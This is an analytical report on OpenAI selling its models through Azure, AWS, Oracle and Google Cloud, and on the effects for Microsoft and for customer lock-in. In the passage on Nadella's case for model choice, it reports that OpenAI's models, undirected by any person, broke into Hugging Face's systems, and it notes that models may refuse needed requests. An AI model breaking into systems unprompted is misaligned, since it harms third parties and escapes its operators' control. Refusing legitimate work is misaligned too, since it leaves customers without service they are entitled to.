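Suppose that in one month OpenAI rents $1 million of servers from AWS, and AWS customers spend $1 million on using OpenAI's models. OpenAI owes Amazon $1 million for the servers. If Amazon keeps 16% of the model sales, the average share that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google in 2025, Amazon owes OpenAI $840,000, minus anything it charges for the computing used to serve those customers.

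### The four distribution deals

The table shows what each cloud offered by early December 2026:

| | Azure | AWS | Oracle | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2021 | 28 April 2026 | Announced 10 June 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Models | GPT-6 Astra and many earlier models | GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-5.6 family, earlier models and cybersecurity models | Models in OpenAI's own API | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
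| Codex | Yes, with the model on Azure | Yes, with the model on AWS | Yes, bought through Oracle | Yes, with the model on Google Cloud |
| Agent services | Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service | Bedrock Managed Agents | No joint service announced | Promised for the Gemini agent |
| Committed spend | Should count, since Microsoft sells the models as an Azure service | Counts | Eligible Oracle credits count | Counts |
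| Release stage | On sale, but Astra began with limited access | On sale, with Managed Agents in public preview | On sale through Oracle's sales staff | Private preview |
| What it lacks | Open access to Astra at launch | Some regions and service levels for Astra at launch | Sales outside the US | Production use |

Azure has sold OpenAI's models the longest, and it got GPT-6 Astra before AWS, as the April amendment requires. On 3 September 2026, Microsoft began rolling out the model through a limited access program in Microsoft Foundry, its service for building AI applications. AWS made it generally available five days later.

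AWS has added OpenAI's models quickly since April. The first release was a limited preview. OpenAI (2026) included GPT-5.5 in the launch, but AWS's Garman said GPT-5.4 was available immediately and GPT-5.5 was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Codex became generally available in June. The three GPT-5.6 models followed on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September.

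Developers on AWS can use Codex from the command line, in its desktop app or inside several code editors, as AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) explains. They can also connect ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

Oracle's arrangement is mainly a way to pay. In June, Oracle presented it as a way to simplify purchasing and billing. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* explains how software on Oracle's cloud can sign in to OpenAI's own service by exchanging an Oracle credential for a short-lived OpenAI one. This suggests that Oracle customers' requests go to OpenAI, unlike AWS customers' requests, which stay on Bedrock. A hospital buying through Oracle would save some paperwork but would probably still have to check how OpenAI handles its data.

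### What Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents adds

Bedrock Managed Agents lets a company run an OpenAI-powered agent on AWS without building all the software around the model. It is the clearest difference between AWS's offer and Google's preview, which provides the models and a connection for Codex.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle damaged deliveries. One case might take a week while the agent reads the complaint, asks the customer for a photo, waits for a reply, contacts the courier and arranges a refund. With an ordinary API, the model could write each message, but the shop's developers would have to build a system to store the case while the agent waits, connect the agent to the order database and control what it can change.

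Managed Agents provides much of that system:

- **The harness.** OpenAI's Codex harness runs the agent, even though the job has nothing to do with coding.
- **Memory and skills.** The agent can keep information between sessions, so it still has the customer's first complaint when the photo arrives. Skills are reusable procedures, such as the shop's rules for refunds.
- **A place to run.** Amazon's AgentCore toolkit supplies the computing environment. It includes tools for running code and using the web, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI's AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026).
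- **Identity and records.** Each agent has its own AWS identity and permissions, and the system logs its actions. The shop could let the agent read orders but stop it from changing prices.

Axios reported that Managed Agents is the new name for the "stateful" product that Amazon and OpenAI announced in February. Both the agent and the model run inside AWS, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*. Since the April amendment, Bedrock can handle the agent's model requests, so they don't have to go to Azure, which settles a practical problem from the dispute with Microsoft.

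AgentCore is also available separately and works with any company's models. The shop could use it to build an agent around Claude or Gemini, but its developers would have to choose a harness and connect more of the parts themselves. Managed Agents does more of that work for them, but they would have to use OpenAI's models.

Amazon (2026) said OpenAI's harness gives faster execution and sharper reasoning, but published no test results with the claim. Managed Agents was still in preview more than seven months after its launch, although it had moved from limited to public preview.

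### What had changed at AWS and Oracle by December

AWS's offer grew again on 1 December, when OpenAI (2026) announced newer cybersecurity models for eligible AWS customers during AWS's annual re:Invent conference. GPT-6 Cyber is available through the Daybreak Red program, while Daybreak Blue provides GPT-6 Sol and Luna for testing a company's defenses. JPMorgan Chase is using the cyber models to simulate attacks on its own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

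To attract customers, OpenAI has also set aside up to $25 million in AWS credits for companies in essential services. Each eligible customer gets $50,000, which is enough for up to 500 companies. They can spend the credits only on qualifying Daybreak models and must use them by 31 March 2027.

The companies will also send engineers to work together inside customers' AWS environments. This could help a customer that has bought access to a model but can't get a useful application into production.

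OpenAI said its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said demand was higher than the company had expected. Neither statement included a sales figure. OpenAI had no frontier models on Bedrock until April, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point, so it could be growing fastest and still sell far less there than Anthropic.

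In November, AWS Marketplace began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organizations. A company can pay through AWS and count eligible spending toward the amount it has committed to spend there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, these customers will get the same features as direct customers, at the same time. Bedrock is for developers building OpenAI's models into their own software, while ChatGPT Enterprise is a finished product for employees.

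Oracle had moved more slowly. In June, OpenAI promised access "in the coming weeks". By late November, US customers could buy the OpenAI API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, but Oracle still asked them to fill in a form and wait for a salesperson to help them get a private offer, with a price and terms for that customer alone. Companies outside the US could not use the program.

Google's preview also remained small. A month after the Google announcement, Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's global partnerships, described "a few pilots with a few customers" and said there was pent-up demand (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*).

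### Where OpenAI rents its computers

OpenAI's compute deals are much older than most of its distribution deals. The table lists the main agreements with the five cloud providers. The Oracle figure comes from a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, and the other figures come from company announcements.

| Supplier | Agreement | Sum | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Exclusive supplier from July 2019 | Another $250 billion of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | Exclusivity ended in January 2025 and the right of first refusal in October 2025 |
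| Oracle | Stargate partner from January 2025, with a larger contract later that year | About $300 billion over roughly five years | Oracle also began selling access to OpenAI's products in 2026 |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | Up to $11.9 billion | Two expansions in 2025 raised the total to as much as $22.4 billion |
| Google | Finalized in May 2025 | Not disclosed | Google also began offering OpenAI's frontier models in October 2026 |
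| AWS | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | The companies added $100 billion over eight years in February 2026, and AWS began selling the models in April |

Excluding Google, these sums come to about $710 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was a little more than $40 billion, so the total was nearly 18 times that. OpenAI doesn't owe it all at once, because the contracts run for different periods. Some of the sums are upper limits, and the companies may have changed the terms without announcing it.

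The $500 billion announced for Stargate isn't a payment to Oracle. It covers the whole project, which also involved the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

凤凰网, citing CNBC, reported that Google's 2025 deal gave OpenAI more capacity for ChatGPT and its API. The Star reported that the two companies had discussed a deal for months, but that OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft had prevented them from signing earlier. The deal gave Google no right to sell OpenAI's frontier models.

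Google's role in running the API seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the API was exclusive to Azure. The exclusivity may have covered which cloud could offer the API to customers, while OpenAI could use other suppliers' machines for some of the work behind it. The companies have not published the contract language that would settle this.

### Why OpenAI wants to sell on every cloud

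OpenAI needs more business customers, and many potential customers already buy most of their computing from one of these providers. Fried wrote that the Google deal lets OpenAI reach companies that don't have a separate relationship with OpenAI. Sales teams at Google or AWS can offer OpenAI's models to companies whose contracts, security requirements and budgets they already know.

Kapase told Haranas that OpenAI sees cloud marketplaces as "scale", partly because their customers have already committed so much money. Google's cloud backlog, for example, is $561 billion, although customers can't spend all of it on AI models.

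Shub Bhowmick, the chief executive of Tredence, gave Haranas another reason. Developers often want different models for designing, building and testing software, and they can choose among them on a cloud platform. If OpenAI's models are missing, a developer may pick another company's. Tredence, a consulting company that works with both OpenAI and Google Cloud, benefits when businesses buy more AI, but the argument is plausible, especially for small projects that don't justify adding a new supplier.

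Competition with Anthropic makes selling through other clouds more urgent for OpenAI. Anthropic made nearly half of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while Microsoft's contract kept OpenAI's frontier models off both. When OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock, Garman said customers no longer had to choose between staying on AWS and using OpenAI, SiliconANGLE reported.

But AWS isn't favoring OpenAI over Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both. On 2 December, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock and a way for regulated companies to run Claude in their own data centers. Being on AWS gives OpenAI a chance to win Anthropic's customers, but it still has to persuade them that its models are better or cheaper.

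OpenAI also wants to sell shares to the public. More sales to businesses could help it convince investors that it can pay for its computing commitments and doesn't depend too heavily on ChatGPT subscriptions. In April, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to maximize their business before likely public offerings.

The valuation OpenAI wants makes growth more important. In October, it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 凤凰网. That is 64% more than the $852 billion investors valued it at earlier in the year, and about 35 times its annualized revenue in September. Investors may not have agreed to the higher valuation.

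Delaying the offering to the first half of 2027 gives OpenAI's cloud sales more time to grow before investors see full accounts. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed it for that reason.

### What OpenAI gives up

A company that sells through a cloud provider usually pays it a fee. AWS charged the same prices on Bedrock as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.6 models, so any cut Amazon takes leaves less for OpenAI. OpenAI also gave up its share of Microsoft's sales on Azure so it could sell elsewhere.

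As with the Google deal, those costs pay off only if the clouds bring in enough new customers, and OpenAI hasn't published how many of its Bedrock customers are new.

Each cloud also needs its own version of the service, because engineers have to connect the same model to different login systems, request formats and data centers. AWS released the GPT-5.6 models in July but didn't add several ways of connecting to them until 17 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) lists those additions, along with a system that sends requests to whichever region has capacity.

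GPT-6 Astra also had limits when it reached AWS. According to AWS's documentation for the model, one of its two connection points worked only in Oregon, and customers could buy only standard pay-per-token service, so they couldn't reserve capacity or pay for priority. An airline building an assistant for passengers with canceled flights might need reserved capacity, since thousands of people could use it at once during a storm.

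OpenAI and AWS share this work, but a feature that works in OpenAI's own API can still arrive late elsewhere, and customers may blame OpenAI for the delay. Altman told the re:Invent audience that OpenAI wants to release its cyber models on its own platform and on Bedrock on the same day, which would remove the release delay for those models.

OpenAI also has less direct contact with customers who buy through a cloud provider. AWS manages their accounts and billing, and Amazon says customers can use GPT-6 Astra without sharing their data with OpenAI. For the cyber models that AWS released in August, Amazon says nobody can access customers' prompts or the models' answers.

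This privacy is a large part of what customers are paying for, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to learn from them. Suppose an insurer stops using GPT-6 Astra because the model keeps misreading handwritten claim forms. If the insurer bought directly, it might report the problem to OpenAI's staff and send examples, but if it bought through AWS, OpenAI might see only a drop in sales. The joint engineering teams could help, since OpenAI's engineers will work alongside some AWS customers, but they can't work with everyone who buys a model on Bedrock.

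## How did Microsoft, investors and analysts respond?

Microsoft responded to losing its exclusive rights by promoting Azure as a place to use many companies' models, including Microsoft's own. OpenAI is still one of Microsoft's largest customers and brought it $10 billion of revenue in July–September 2026. Microsoft published its results for that quarter on 28 October, a week after the Google deal, and its shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading.

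### The April amendment

On 29 April, two days after announcing the amendment, Microsoft reported its results for January–March. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that the annualized revenue of Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion, up 123% in a year. Business customers had also signed contracts for $627 billion of future revenue, about twice as much as a year earlier.

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in the amendment but gained other terms in return. Any change in its share price that day would have reflected both the loss and the gains, along with investors' expectations for the coming results, so it would be a poor measure of what the exclusivity was worth.

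### The October deal with Google

The October deal gave investors less new information. Share prices move mostly on surprises, and investors had known since April that OpenAI could sell on any cloud. AWS had already been selling OpenAI's models for months. The main unknowns were when Google would start and on what terms, and the companies did not publish the financial terms.

The sums were also small for Microsoft. If Azure customers moved $1 billion a year of OpenAI usage to Google, Azure would lose less than 1% of its sales, which were running at about $133 billion a year.

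Microsoft's public comments that month were about choice. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, Nadella promised customers "greater capability, choice, control, and cost efficiency". According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call with analysts, he said customers could compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on individual coding tasks. The summary doesn't mention the Google deal, although it could have left out a brief remark.

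Mike Leone argues that customers will keep paying for Google's other cloud services whichever model they choose, and the same argument applies to Microsoft. A bank with its databases on Azure has little reason to move them just because Google now sells GPT-6 Astra.

### Why Microsoft's shares rose on 28 October

Microsoft's earnings and revenue were higher than analysts had forecast. The figures below come from Wheatley (2026), *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Earnings per share exclude gains and losses on Microsoft's OpenAI stake.

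| July–September 2026 | Analysts' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $90.69 billion | $92.28 billion |
| Azure revenue | $32.32 billion | $33.17 billion |
| Earnings per share | $4.73 | $4.89 |

Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion, the first quarterly dollar figure Microsoft had published for Azure. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on data centers and other long-term assets, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

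Investors had been waiting to see whether Azure would keep growing quickly and whether products such as Copilot would bring in solid revenue (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The results included good news on Azure, which is enough to explain the rise without the Google deal.

Alphabet reported its results the same day. Herrera noted weaker advertising performance, and Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. The results covered a quarter that ended before the OpenAI deal, so a fall in Alphabet's shares after them would not be evidence that investors disliked the deal.

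Microsoft's quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before Google opened its preview, so the preview could not have reduced the Azure revenue reported for that quarter. The results are a partial test of the April amendment, because AWS was selling OpenAI's models during the quarter.

Microsoft's forecast for October–December is slightly more useful, because managers issued it a week after the Google announcement. They expected Azure to grow 49% to 50%, a little faster than before, so they evidently didn't expect Google's preview to hurt Azure much by the end of the year.

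### What the $10 billion includes

OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in July–September, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices together.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. The $10 billion was about two-thirds higher than that average.

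Microsoft publishes these figures because its large stake makes OpenAI a "related party" under accounting rules, which require companies to disclose business with such parties. Its annual report describes the $24.1 billion as revenue from "commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments", but doesn't separate the revenue share from other payments, such as those for computing. The quarterly figure probably covers the same things.

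A rough split is possible. OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $40 billion in September, so it took in about $10 billion that quarter, or somewhat less if sales were rising. At the reported rate of 20%, Microsoft's share would be about $2 billion. The other $8 billion or so, nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue, would be mostly for computing on Azure.

The $10 billion shouldn't include what other businesses pay to use OpenAI's models on Azure. When an insurer sends a damage report to GPT-6 Astra on Azure, the insurer pays Microsoft, so the revenue comes from the insurer rather than OpenAI. Those are the sales Google is most likely to take, and the OpenAI figure doesn't reveal whether Microsoft is losing them.

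The Google deal could still affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. If it increases OpenAI's total revenue, Microsoft may receive more from its share of that revenue. But if customers switch from OpenAI's own API to Google Cloud, OpenAI may need to rent fewer Azure machines to serve them.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June, about a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year. Microsoft could therefore lose a lot of money if OpenAI became unable to pay. The debt doesn't show that OpenAI was late, because customers often pay after they use a service.

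### Does 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue come from OpenAI?

In August 2026, after Microsoft published its annual report, an estimate circulated that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) presented this as a serious risk for Microsoft. *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost, gave the two numbers behind the estimate, the $24.1 billion from OpenAI and the $37 billion run rate from April. It concluded that OpenAI's share was more than half and probably about 70%.

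Dividing one number by the other gives 65%:

$24.1 billion ÷ $37 billion ≈ 65%

But the $24.1 billion is a full-year total, while the $37 billion is one quarter's sales projected over a year. Microsoft's AI business was growing quickly, so its actual sales for the year were probably lower than $37 billion.

Steady growth would explain the higher estimate. A run rate of $37 billion means about $9.2 billion in January–March, and growth of 123% a year means about 22% a quarter. On that pattern, AI sales in the fiscal year's four quarters would have been about $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.2 billion and $11.3 billion, or $34.3 billion in total:

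$24.1 billion ÷ $34.3 billion ≈ 70%

The estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that Microsoft counts all its revenue from OpenAI as part of its AI business. If Microsoft leaves out the revenue share, for example, OpenAI's part of that business would be smaller. Microsoft could have reduced the uncertainty by updating its AI total in July, but it didn't.

The estimate is also out of date. By September, OpenAI alone was bringing in $10 billion a quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year, which is more than Microsoft's entire AI business in March. If Microsoft's AI total includes that money, it must have grown since March, but OpenAI's share of it could have risen or fallen.

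### Nadella's argument for model choice

Before the Google deal, Nadella had already been arguing for using several companies' models. On the July earnings call, he said Microsoft was building systems that keep the harness, the customer's data and the agent's memory separate from any one model, so a company could replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. "Every model is substitutable," he said, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*.

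Nadella said Microsoft's own MAI-Code-1-Flash could handle common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for less money.

He also argued that relying on one model is risky. A developer might withdraw it, or the model might refuse a request the customer needs fulfilled. Nadella pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models, without a person directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A security team might need a second company's model to repair damage done by the first. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra before Google's preview is another reason a customer might want a replacement ready.

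Microsoft has the catalogue to support this strategy. Millward counted more than 11,000 models in it, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Nadella said the number of customers using models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since January. He didn't say how many such customers there were, so the increase could have started from a small number.

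By October, Microsoft was also selling Copilot Fusion, which divides work among models. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft said the product could match the quality of the best models up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. These are best-case figures, so a typical customer would save less. Microsoft expects its own MAI models to come close to the leading models' abilities within three to six months of those models' release.

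Nadella's argument suits Microsoft, which sells the software and data services that become more valuable if companies can easily swap models. It also makes the loss of exclusivity sound less important. But Microsoft benefited for years from customers who came to Azure for OpenAI's models because they thought no others were good enough. If those customers still think so, his argument gives them no reason to stay on Azure, because they can get the same models from AWS now and from Google eventually.

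### The case that Microsoft has lost an advantage

Microsoft's exclusivity gave companies a reason to choose Azure even if they preferred another cloud. A retailer that kept its data on AWS but wanted GPT for customer service might open an Azure account, then start using Azure's storage and databases too. Now the retailer can stay on AWS, and Microsoft loses both the model sale and the chance to sell the retailer its other services.

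This kind of loss would be hard to see in Microsoft's results. Companies rarely move existing systems quickly, so the first sign would be companies starting new projects outside Azure. Existing customers could keep spending more each year while Microsoft's share of new business fell.

Google Cloud was already winning a great deal of business and growing more than twice as fast as Azure when it began offering OpenAI's frontier models, one of Azure's attractions. The difference in growth doesn't prove that Azure was losing customers to Google.

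Azure's strong growth is weaker evidence against this view than it appears. Customers wanted more computing than Azure could supply, and its managers expected some rented capacity to arrive late. A cloud provider in this position can lose some customers to a rival and still sell everything it has, so its revenue depends largely on how quickly it can add machines.

Revenue from Foundry, the service through which Azure customers buy AI models, more than tripled in the year to July–September, even though AWS had begun selling OpenAI's models. But AlphaSense attributes the growth partly to Microsoft giving Foundry's customers more computing capacity and using its processors more efficiently. Foundry also sells other developers' models, so its revenue doesn't show how well OpenAI's models were selling.

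### The case that Microsoft has kept what matters most

Microsoft can still make a lot of money from OpenAI without exclusive rights. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. If it spends about $8 billion a quarter, as the rough split above suggests, meeting that commitment would take nearly eight years. OpenAI can give new business to other suppliers, but it can't easily get out of a commitment that large.

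Microsoft also owns about 25% of OpenAI, down from 27% in October 2025. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $213 billion. By the end of June, Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised.

Very little of that gain appears in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method, recording a share of OpenAI's gains and losses instead of updating the stake to the latest market price. All its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, totaled $12.0 billion on its balance sheet. The stake still affects reported profit, reducing net income by $3.1 billion in July–September 2025 and adding $0.2 billion a year later. Between those two quarters, Microsoft's profit rose 32% with the stake included and 18% without it.

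The revenue share means Microsoft may even earn something when a competitor sells OpenAI's models. Suppose a retailer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Google Cloud, and Microsoft receives the full 20% it reportedly gets. The effect on Microsoft depends on where the retailer would otherwise have spent the money. The table uses Microsoft's average cloud gross margin of 66%, which is what remains after the direct costs of providing a service:

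| What would have happened without the Google deal | Profit lost on Azure | Revenue share gained | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer would not have bought OpenAI's models | $0 | $20 | Gains $20 |
| It would have bought them on Azure, which now has idle machines | $66 | $20 | Loses $46 |
| It would have bought them on Azure, which sells the freed capacity to someone else | $0 | $20 | Gains $20 |

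These assumptions about the revenue share are generous, because the share may not fully cover sales through Google and stops at the cap. The 66% is also an average that includes office software, and running AI models is probably less profitable. Still, the table shows why the computing shortage matters. While Azure can resell the capacity, Microsoft loses little when a customer for OpenAI's models leaves. Once Azure has spare capacity, Microsoft would need $230 of new OpenAI sales on other clouds to make up for each $100 that left Azure.

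Lower costs may also help Microsoft compete for those customers. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, and it has begun running OpenAI's models on its own Maia 200 chips, which it said in July gave 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it was using. Microsoft could use the savings to charge less than Google or keep them as profit.

Microsoft has also found other AI companies to work with. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reported. Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, and a $3.2 billion gain on that stake added 33 cents to Microsoft's earnings per share in April–June, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). In July, Microsoft said customers would be able to run Mistral's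 models on its Sovereign Cloud, a service for governments and companies that need close control over where their data goes.

None of these companies is likely to replace OpenAI soon. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages about $6.8 billion a year, while OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in three months. Microsoft can offer customers thousands of models, but its AI revenue still depends heavily on OpenAI.

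The evidence so far suggests that Microsoft has kept most of what matters. It has more demand than it can meet, its revenue from OpenAI is rising, and its managers expected Azure to grow slightly faster after the Google announcement. Losing exclusivity could cost Microsoft more once Azure, AWS and Google Cloud have enough machines to meet demand and have to compete harder for each customer.

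## Does selling models on every large cloud make customers less dependent?

Selling models on every large cloud makes it easier for customers to change models, but only slightly easier to change clouds. A bank on Google Cloud can replace GPT with Claude without moving its data, though it still has to adapt and test its software. If the bank moves to AWS, it can keep the same model but has to rebuild much of the system around it.

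After the October deal, the Korean journalist 최 (2026) wrote in *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁* that business customers were no longer tied to one cloud provider and could combine models, data systems and pricing as they liked. But 최 also wrote that cloud marketplaces, spending commitments and data controls directly influence which models companies choose. Both can be true, because a customer can have more models to choose from and still find it hard to leave its cloud.

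### Changing models on Google Cloud

Suppose a London bank uses GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud to run an agent that handles disputed card payments. (The bank would have to wait for general availability, since preview customers can't use the models in production.) The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the payment and checks the bank's rules. It then drafts a refund or passes the case to an employee.

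To try Gemini or Claude, the bank's developers select the new model and, if necessary, change the format of the agent's requests. The bank's customer records stay where they are, its employees keep the same permissions, and the charges still appear on its Google invoice.

The agent's prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, may need more work. Suppose the bank uses them to instruct the model to pass "unusual" cases to an employee. GPT might pass on 5% of disputes and the new model 15%. If the bank handles 10,000 disputes a month, its staff would get 1,000 extra cases, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. The bank could fix the problem by defining "unusual" more clearly, but it would have to discover the problem first.

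The bank could test both models on 500 old disputes and compare their decisions with the correct ones. Some tests may need changing, because a test that looks for a phrase GPT always used could fail a correct answer from Claude. The bank also has to check that the new model uses its tools properly, for example by looking up the right payment before drafting a refund.

The bank's privacy team also has to check the new model's data terms, which depend on the developer and, for Claude, on who runs it.

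All this can still be worthwhile. Suppose the bank spends $40,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory price was a fifth of the usual starting price for Astra, so the same number of tokens would cost $8,000. If the change takes $200,000 of staff time, the bank recovers that in a little over six months:

$200,000 ÷ $32,000 a month = 6.25 months

But the leading developers released new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, and the bank can't spend $200,000 every time a better one appears. It would probably switch only for a large improvement or saving, though being able to switch could still help it negotiate prices.

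Google also decides which models it offers and who can use them. It can withdraw a model the bank relies on or make Gemini easier to find. It has some reason to favor Gemini because it has to share the revenue from GPT.

A cloud provider can also see which models its customers use. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that at least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and used the results in business decisions. Google could use similar data to see where GPT is winning customers and improve Gemini for the same work. OpenAI can see its own sales but not how they compare with Gemini's.

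### Moving the agent to AWS

A year later, the bank wants to move the agent to AWS. If the agent uses Claude or GPT, most of the prompts and tests should carry over, because AWS sells those models too. If the bank chose Gemini because it was cheaper, the move is harder. AWS doesn't sell Gemini, so the bank has to change models again or keep sending requests to Google.

The table compares the two moves, assuming the bank chose Claude:

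| | GPT to Claude on Google Cloud | Claude on Google Cloud to AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes | Stays |
| Prompts | Need checking and probably some rewriting | Mostly stay |
| Tests | Need rerunning, and some need rewriting | Need rerunning |
| Customer records | Stay | Move, or stay and travel between clouds |
| Logins and permissions | Stay | Need rebuilding |
| Connections to databases and other tools | Mostly stay | Need rebuilding or redirecting |
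| Spending commitment to Google | Purchases still count | Purchases no longer count |

Cloud providers often charge customers egress fees to transfer stored data out. At a hypothetical rate of 8 cents per gigabyte, moving 500 terabytes would cost $40,000.

The bank could avoid most of that by leaving the records with Google and running only the agent on AWS. If each dispute required one megabyte of data, transferring the data for 10,000 disputes a month would take 10 gigabytes and cost 80 cents. Egress fees are therefore a much smaller obstacle to moving an agent than to moving a whole database.

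Controlling the agent's access would be harder. On Google Cloud, the bank has already set which records the agent may read and which actions it may take. AWS uses a different permissions system, so the bank would have to rewrite those rules and make them work across both clouds. A mistake could let the agent read accounts it shouldn't see. The bank would also have to check where AWS processes the data, since a cloud provider may not offer every model in every region.

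The Google access controls that OpenAI promotes to regulated companies can therefore make it harder for the bank to leave Google Cloud, because it would have to replace every control it relies on.

The bank's spending commitment could also keep it at Google if it hasn't yet reached its minimum.

Even AI companies can take a long time to change clouds. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later, according to the FTC. Moving one bank's agent would be a far smaller job, and AI can now do much of the programming, but the bank's staff would still have to approve the new permissions and data arrangements.

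### How often customers change clouds

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers switched cloud providers each year. Large customers often used more than one cloud, but usually spent most of their money with one provider.

The CMA also found that egress fees and technical differences between clouds locked customers into their first choice. A low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since many may be satisfied. The CMA did not find that committed spend agreements harmed competition. These agreements affected where customers ran their software, but competing providers could still make profitable offers to win those customers.

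The CMA found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, although it expected that to change. Few companies would probably have moved to Google Cloud in 2025 just because it added GPT. But the finding is more than a year old, and businesses now rely on AI much more.

Microsoft's older software can also affect which cloud is cheapest. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charged its own cloud customers. If the bank's payment system runs on that software, Azure could be cheaper even though all three clouds sell the same AI model.

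### What the UK has done since

The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it set binding rules for them. In March 2026 the CMA instead chose to work with both companies on voluntary changes. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), these included:

- dropping egress fees for UK customers who switch providers, for a period of at least 180 days
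- lowering fees for customers who move data between clouds they use together, which the law firm Macfarlanes describes as a cap at cost
- connecting their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's
- giving customers and competitors a way to request better connections between services

The CMA also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. For example, an agent could rewrite much of the London bank's software for AWS.

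Kip Meek, who chaired the cloud investigation, called the voluntary approach "sensible and pragmatic" in an interview with The Stack. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that such commitments are hard to enforce. Civo competes with the companies involved, but a voluntary promise does give a regulator less power than a binding rule.

By October, AWS and Microsoft had built direct connections to other clouds, starting with Google's, and dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, which the bank would also find difficult. It could still open a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

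The bank would get only part of the benefit. The direct connections could help it use Google and AWS together. But the promises on fees came from AWS and Microsoft, so a customer leaving Google has to rely on Google's own terms.

On 19 November the CMA asked developers for evidence on how they manage access and use Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Responses were due on 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). The CMA plans its next cloud update for spring 2027.

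The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software, opening an investigation in May and proposing strategic market status for that business in October. It wants to examine what Microsoft charges competing clouds for its software and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and calls its products open, Stanciuc reported. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

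### Ties between cloud providers and AI developers

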